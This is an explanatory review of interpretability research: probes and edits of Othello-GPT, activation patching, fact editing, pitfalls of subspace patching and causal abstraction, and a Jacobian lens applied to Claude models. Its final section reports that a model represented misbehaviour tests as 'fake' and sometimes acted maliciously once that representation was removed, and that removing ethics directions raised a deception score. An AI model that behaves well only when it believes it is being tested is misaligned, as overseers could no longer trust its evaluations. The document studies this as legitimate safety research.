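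Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they removed a disc. This simple edit worked at least as well as the earlier adjustments. The direction is also easier to interpret, because the same value always means "mine", whichever player is moving.

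Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal representation of the board only partly explains its predictions. After about the thirtieth move, the network often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than it identified the full board. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so simple clues may be enough to predict them. Yet editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions, reducing the average error from 1.99 to 0.11. They suggest that the network has several ways of predicting legal moves. They also suggest that early layers may make a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board.

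Two recent studies test the claim about information more thoroughly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that the models learned similar features of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the original probes with baselines that do not compute which discs change colour. The best-informed baseline uses the board with every disc in its original colour. This baseline is hard to beat because many discs keep or regain that colour, which can be identified from the list of moves alone. The study concludes that the claim about a world model holds most strongly for "mine" and "yours".

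### Many local rules

A world model is a network's internal description of its surroundings and how they change. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of Othello-GPT as a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. A game can have 60 moves, but the network has only eight layers and no loops that would let it use the finished board after one move as the starting point for the next, so it probably does not replay the game in order, as a person would.

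In 2024, researchers who traced individual units found many narrow rules. One unit responds when a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are already occupied. It then pushes the network toward representing B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule applies only to those squares, even though the same pattern can occur elsewhere on the board. Because the rule does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct the error.

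Other units respond to patterns that make a particular move legal. The researchers found 610 that did so almost perfectly. When they switched off such units in the middle layers, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of about 1.5 per cent, which suggests that many units contribute to predicting each move. Their best guess was that the network relies on a collection of independent rules of thumb, though they could not exclude a more general algorithm alongside them.

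This is evidence against a compact set of rules that the network applies everywhere, but not against a representation of the board. Many narrow rules can together produce an accurate representation, just as many simple cells found the depths in Marr's stereo network. Later layers can use that representation regardless of how earlier layers computed it.

At least one game-playing network relies on more than rules about the current position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, represents the best moves later in a sequence. In some positions, these representations are crucial for its choice of the next move.

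### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can predict legal moves well without keeping track of the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that continues until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, most columns stay open until near the end, so a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time without any information about where the discs are.

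Vafa and colleagues test whether a network treats longer sequences consistently. The first test, compression, uses two sequences that lead to the same state. For example, driving one block east and then one north may lead to the same corner as driving north and then east. The network should allow exactly the same continuations after both. The second test, distinction, uses sequences that lead to different states. The network should identify the continuations that are possible from one state but not from the other.

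Suppose, using invented numbers, that four short routes are possible from corner P but not from corner Q. The network accepts three routes from P that it rejects from Q, and two of these are among the four. Its precision is then 2/3, the share of its differences that are real, and its recall is 2/4, the share of real differences that it found. A network could choose a valid next turn at both corners every time and still score badly on both measures.

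Vafa and colleagues tested networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, which the researchers modelled as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The networks chose a valid next turn almost every time and often found the shortest route, and their activations appeared to encode the taxi's location. But when the researchers reconstructed a map from the networks' routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. The reconstruction may exaggerate the problem, since rare mistakes could add many false streets. However, the networks also did much worse when the researchers introduced detours, which suggests a real weakness.

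According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an Othello-GPT network trained on random games passed the coherence tests, but one trained on championship games did not. Probes had also suggested that the championship network represented the board less well, since they were wrong about at least 9 per cent of its squares. Random games include strange positions that experts tend to avoid and in which shortcuts fail. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that a network recovers the structure of its world only as far as its training data require it to.

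In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and co-authors studied what trained networks carry over to new tasks by training them further on small amounts of new data and examining how they extrapolated. A network that had learned to predict planetary orbits did not extrapolate forces according to Newton's law of gravity. Networks trained on Othello tended to group boards by which next moves were legal. On a new task, they could therefore give similar answers for two boards with different discs but the same legal moves, although probes can distinguish the boards.

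The edits show that Othello-GPT uses information about individual discs to predict moves, but the later test suggests that such networks do not readily rely on the same information when they learn something new. *Agentic Large Language Models* says that a network has a world model in a weak sense if the state of its world can be decoded from its activations. A world model in the strong sense must also be coherent, affect what the network does and help it in new situations. The original Othello-GPT meets the first two of these extra conditions reasonably well, but it is doubtful that it meets the third.

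AI researcher Andrew Ng cited Othello-GPT as evidence that language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the evidence shows more than a correlation that only a researcher could use. But it distinguishes using an acquired map from being able to make new ones, since someone can follow a map of Manhattan expertly without being able to map Boston.

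### Harding's three criteria

We can ask whether Othello-GPT represents the board without deciding whether it has a world model. In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for representation in language models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) and *Representation in large language models* (2025) both describe them. A pattern of activations must carry information about a property of the input (information), the system must use this information to perform a task (use), and it must be possible for the activations to be wrong about the property (misrepresentation). These criteria are close to the definition of a representation used so far, but Harding also explains how probes and interventions can test them.

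Othello-GPT meets the information criterion well, since simple probes identify the state of nearly every square and do much worse on an untrained network. It also meets the use criterion, because changing the represented board changes the predicted moves to match. The network's history strengthens the case. Training adjusted its weights to reduce errors in predicting moves, so later layers probably came to depend on these activations because they indicated the board, as Dretske required.

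*Representation in large language models* objects that Harding's criteria apply only to single tasks. If a state represents the board for one task but not another, calling it a representation explains less about the network as a whole. But later work by Vafa and his co-authors gives a reason to keep judging representations one task at a time. The board clearly matters when Othello-GPT predicts moves, but it may matter much less when a similar network learns a new task.

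Misrepresentation is harder to establish. When an experimenter edits a disc in the network's activations, they indicate a board that differs from the real one, and the network predicts moves accordingly. This is a case of error, but one the experimenter produced. When a probe gives the wrong owner for a disc in an ordinary game, the network may have represented the board wrongly, or the probe may have decoded the activations incorrectly. *Use and usability* (2026) argues that researchers can speak of misrepresentation only if they assume something about the system's task or which format the system can use.

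*Representation in large language models* would drop this criterion, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain success and failure. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), however, describes a small network that judges whether two pairs of faces match in the same way. One of the network's internal states indicates whether the faces in a pair show the same expression. If that state indicates "same" when the expressions differ, the error may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

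Researchers could look for errors of this kind in Othello-GPT. In the tests for *How High Is 0.6?*, the network chose an illegal move in only 34 of 58,992 positions. It made more mistakes after a player had missed a turn for lack of a legal move. The list of moves does not mark missed turns, so the network might then treat the wrong player's discs as "mine". If its illegal moves would be legal on the board that a probe decodes from its activations, it probably made them because it misrepresented the board. If they would be illegal on that board too, the fault probably lies in how later layers use the representation.

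## Reading a language model's internal states as causes, 2022–2026

Researchers knew what Othello-GPT's activations ought to represent, but with a language model trained on ordinary text they have to guess. If the model correctly names the capital of the state containing Dallas, it may have worked out that the state is Texas, or it may have learned to associate Dallas directly with Austin. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers can tell which one the model used only by experimenting on its activations.

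### One pass forward, then around again

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nearly all current ones are transformers. For each token in the text so far, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as little more than a code for that token. Each layer's attention part adds information from earlier tokens to these numbers, and its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) adds the result of processing each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

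Attention lets a layer use what earlier layers computed for earlier tokens, but no signal returns to an earlier layer, so computing the probabilities for one token is strictly feed-forward. A program then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The last layer's output thus affects the first layer's next input, which makes the process as a whole recurrent. However, with a vocabulary of 100,000, each chosen token carries at most about 17 bits back to the first layer, whereas the residual stream has thousands of numbers at every position.

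Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that a transformer can extend its reasoning beyond its fixed number of layers only by writing tokens and reading them back. Many models do this by writing out steps before they answer, and these steps affect later tokens because the network reads them. Activations can also carry steps that never appear in the text, and a model could write plausible steps after its activations had settled the answer. Evidence about the text is therefore not automatically evidence about the activations.

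Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". It answered 49 without writing any steps. Inside the network, 21 became the most prominent number about 71 per cent of the way through the layers. The next result, 42, followed at about 79 per cent, and 49 became the most prominent only in the final layers. This sequence is close to the fixed series of representations that Marr described for vision.

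Successive layers can also do work that people associate with loops. In another experiment, the team took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of the codes for two countries. In early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38 per cent of the way through the network, they stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them at a threshold. For a single token, though not for a paragraph, the transformer is feed-forward, and its layers resemble the version of Marr and Poggio's stereo network in which each round of updating has its own sheet of cells.

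### Copying a state from one run to another

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which activations matter for an answer. They replace an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced a version called causal tracing. They run the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then again with random noise added to the codes for "The Space Needle". In a third run, they keep the noise but restore some of the activations from the first run.

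Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, express the result as a fraction:

effect = (p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy)

Each p is the probability of the correct answer, here "Seattle", in one of the three runs. An effect of 0 means restoring the activations made no difference, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the original probability. For the Space Needle, the probability was 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring one group of activations raised it to a hypothetical 0.47, the effect would be 0.469/0.922, or about 0.51.

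A large effect shows that the restored activations are sufficient to bring back the answer when the rest of the run is noisy, but not that they are necessary. Researchers can test necessity by copying noisy activations into a normal run. The model may still give the answer if the same information reaches the output by another route, just as monkeys could still judge motion after researchers silenced LIP.

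Patching is also better at showing where information is than what it is. Suppose copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The activation might represent the Eiffel Tower, France or the next word. To find out which, a researcher needs a question that the model would answer differently in each case.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

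In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The units in its MLPs are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore trained a replacement for the MLPs with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many respond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

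The team used the replacement to compute an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then grouped features with similar meanings. In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote features that push the model to name a capital. Together these promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that doesn't go through "Texas".

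A graph of the replacement is only a hypothesis about Claude, so the team tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and Claude named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features left the "Texas" features largely unchanged. When the team suppressed the features that push towards naming a capital, Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

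The most informative test changed only the intermediate step. The team ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The change in behaviour could be predicted from what the altered features represented, as it could when Newsome and colleagues stimulated motion cells in monkeys.

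A failed swap is weaker evidence against the two-step route than a successful swap is for it, because the shortcut can hide the route's effect. Suppose, with invented scores, that the route through "Texas" adds 3 points to "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. After the swap, "Sacramento" has 3 points and "Austin" still has 1, so the answer changes. If the shortcut added 4 points instead, Claude would still say "Austin" after the swap, even though it had also worked out the state.

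Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from that quarter. Each graph also includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement model fails to reproduce. The graphs treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they can't explain why the network moved information from one token to another. The way the team held earlier activations in place guaranteed some agreement between the graph and the experiments, so they give most weight to changes in Claude's answers. The study is good evidence that Claude used a representation of Texas for this prompt, but it doesn't establish how often Claude answers such questions in two steps.

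### Locating a fact and editing it

One would expect the place where a model stores a fact to be the place to change it. Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for that place. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

Hase and colleagues compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit there, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

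One reason for the weak relationship may be that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the team found a similarly weak relationship with three other editing methods and other measures of success. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and forcing a model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Tracing predicted success best in the last task, which most resembles tracing itself, but even there it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

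Hase and colleagues still think tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact, but they think editing shows where an engineer can override that information. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit shows that a layer can produce an answer, but not that it normally does, just as lighting a lamp by connecting a battery partway along its wire doesn't show where the current normally comes from. This objection applies less to the Dallas study because it also suppressed features that were active in the ordinary run.

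### Patches that create their own effect

Researchers often want to patch a single direction in a network's activations, because one layer carries information about many things at once. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training, adjusting it until copying the activations along it from one run to another produces the desired answer.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the resulting direction can mislead. If a and b are the activations in two runs and v is a direction of length 1, copying from a into b along v gives

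b′ = b + (v·a − v·b) v

In a hypothetical example, a layer has two activations, x and y. x is 1 when the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and −1 when it is about the Colosseum, but no later layer uses x. Later layers do use y, and the model would answer "Paris" if y rose to 1, but y is 0 for both prompts. The activations are a = (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and b = (−1, 0) for the Colosseum. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies different parts of a into b.

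| What the researcher copies | New activations | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Only the direction (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| Only the direction (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |

Copying everything has no effect on the answer, because this layer plays no part in it. But copying along (1, 1) changes the answer to "Paris". That direction combines x, which differs between the runs but doesn't affect the answer, with y, which could affect the answer but normally doesn't vary. Copying along it turns the difference in x into a change in y, which activates a pathway that was inactive in both runs.

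Makelov and colleagues found this in a real model that had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer seemed to change where the model located a name in the sentence, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did seem to carry this information, and confirmed its role with further experiments on how the model used it. The problem is therefore relying on the final answer alone. They also showed that editing a fact with a method like ROME is roughly equivalent to patching one direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact, which may explain what Hase and colleagues found.

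One could also say that the layer represents the landmark twice, along (1, 1) and along (1, −1). The activations along both directions differ between the two runs, but their effects on y normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP layer between two parts of a network that exchange information would then contain such a pair. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues dispute their interpretation.

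In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose a check that doesn't depend on who is right. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole, as +1 and −1 add up to 0 in the table. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state has an opposite effect. On one widely used benchmark, the typical score for DAS was two to three times the score for copying the whole state. Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding it for larger effects. So a larger effect is not a sign that researchers have found a concept more precisely, and they should also report the effect of copying the whole state.

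### When any network fits any algorithm

Swapping Texas for California tests one step of a simple causal model in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. A causal abstraction is the claim that such a model matches the network under corresponding interventions. Setting the state to California makes the simple model output Sacramento, so the network should also output Sacramento after a matching change to its activations. Researchers score the claim by the percentage of interventions after which the two outputs agree.

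To make a matching change in the network, researchers first need a map from its activations to the steps of the simple model. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. They assume, among other things, that different inputs always produce different activations at each layer, and that each layer has some activations that would produce any given output. Roughly, a complicated map can identify the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that produce it, so the map itself performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

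Sutter and colleagues got the same result in experiments on networks that could not solve the task. They used the task with two names and the Pythia language models. With a complicated map, they perfectly matched a simple algorithm to models whose weights were still random. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. When Sutter and colleagues used linear maps, which combine activations as weighted sums, the match was close to perfect only after the model had finished training. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, which the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* reported in 2025 that nobody had found a pretrained large language model using a nonlinear representation to carry out a step of an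 algorithm, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do contain such representations. So the assumption is reasonable for language models for now, but researchers looking mainly for linear representations would be unlikely to find exceptions.

The theorem also does not show whether a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, because it depends on complete knowledge of the network and its activations. Their trained maps did work on held-out examples, but these had the same form as the training examples. A harder test would use questions of a different form. Another useful control is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained network, much as Hewitt and Liang tested their probes on random labels.

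These objections count most against directions and maps that researchers train to produce the answer they are looking for. In the Dallas study, Lindsey and colleagues took the California features from the Oakland prompt and named and grouped their features before testing them, so they predicted "Sacramento" rather than training the features to produce it.

### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues developed a way to find representations without choosing a task first. The work appeared in July 2026, together with an article for general readers, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations would change the last layer's activations, at the same token and at all later ones. They average the results over 1,000 varied texts:

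J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h

where h is the list of activations at the layer under study and h_last is the list at the last layer. Multiplying J by an activation, and then by the network's output matrix, ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. The team calls this the Jacobian lens. It relies on average effects, where an ordinary probe relies on correlations. But an average over many texts doesn't show that the activation has this effect in the text at hand, so they tested that separately.

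One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one in 54 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

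Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, "8", which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" direction had worked only because it already contained a trace of "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The team also built an ordinary probe for each intermediate concept from average activations, and split its direction into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variation, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder changed the answer as predicted in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when the team prevented the remainder from affecting the lens directions. Most of what a probe could use to identify the concept therefore did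 little to produce the answer.

Removing the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. It hardly affected performance on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly, as one would expect if written steps can replace internal ones.

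Gurnee and colleagues compare their findings to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether language models have experiences. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes invited contributions from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory. The theory relies on recurrent connections in the brain, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a transformer has nothing directly comparable within a single pass. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to one token, and the researchers cannot interpret some of its readings.

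### The same reading in a different task

A representation that drives behaviour in one task may not do so in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with one of several questions, and replaced the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for the language, the model said "French". When asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It could also still detect an inserted French sentence.

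The lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, and the results were similar for eight passages. An observer with a perfect probe would have found the same information each time and could not have known that it affected only some of the answers. The state is like the idle unit in the earlier two-unit network, except that here the question determines whether it is idle. The model presumably wrote Spanish because of another state that also carries information about the language.

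In other cases, the task determines whether the information appears in the lens. Claude can break lines of text at a consistent width, which requires some record of their length. While it did this, no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers had no effect. When the team asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and the model answered 46. Replacing the directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65. When the team asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed "F" to "S".

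Steering directions are just as sensitive to context. Researchers steer a model by adding a multiple of a direction to its activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" at that point changed which word was likely to end the second line, but the same change at any other token had no effect.

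Some directions keep their effect across questions. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answer for China each time. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using sixteen questions. The model's top answer was the predicted one in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures occurred when the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, so one can partly predict from an unaltered run whether a swap will work.

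These results also bear on the assumption that cognition can be studied apart from its context. A language model need not have a body, but the surrounding text always gives it a task. Marr held that the viewer's goals don't affect early vision, and Gurnee and colleagues tested a similar idea by placing different questions before the same passage. When the model had to predict the next word, which would be an adjective, "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it had to name the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at several points in the passage. The model predicted a suitable word even when the label was missing, so it must have used the grammatical information in some form. Some of its processing may therefore be as independent of the task as Marr thought early vision was, but researchers would have to check this for each state.

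### When a model acts because of what it represents

These experiments give the third assumption, that representations drive behaviour, better support in language models than it has in most brain areas. The internal states for "Texas" and "spider" carry information, and changing them changes the answer accordingly. As with Othello-GPT's board, training probably gave these states the kind of history that Dretske required. Language models also seem able to meet Barack and Krakauer's stricter standard, that a representation can occur without its usual cause. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the lens, although the word was nowhere in the text.

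Suppose a model says that the capital of the state containing Las Cruces is Phoenix, when it is Santa Fe. One possible explanation is that the model represented Las Cruces as being in Arizona. If so, "Arizona" should be present in this run and "New Mexico" weak or absent, and replacing "Arizona" with "New Mexico" should correct the answer. The same replacement should also change the model's answer about the state's largest city from Phoenix to Albuquerque, because otherwise it might only be making the model say "Santa Fe". Its effect should not greatly exceed that of copying the model's whole internal state from a run that gets the answer right, and unrelated changes of the same size should not have the same effect. If "New Mexico" was active all along, the error arose later, when the model was finding the capital.

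This standard is harder to meet for the behaviour that worries safety researchers, because nobody knows which intermediate steps to expect. In some tests of whether a model would misbehave, Gurnee and colleagues found "fake" and "fictional" in the lens, which suggests that the model represented the situation as a test. When they removed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it otherwise had not. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give that the model behaved well partly because it represented the situation as unreal. But it would also help to add the same representation to a situation that the model treats as real, and see whether its behaviour improves.

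The team came closer to a complete case by creating the representation themselves. They trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not train it on how to behave when uninterrupted. Its behaviour improved anyway, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens while it worked. Removing the directions for 63 ethics-related words raised its score on a test of deception from 0.05 to 0.23, which reversed part of the improvement, so these representations were part of the reason the model had become less deceptive. The rest of the improvement must have come from concepts not on the list or from changes the lens did not detect.
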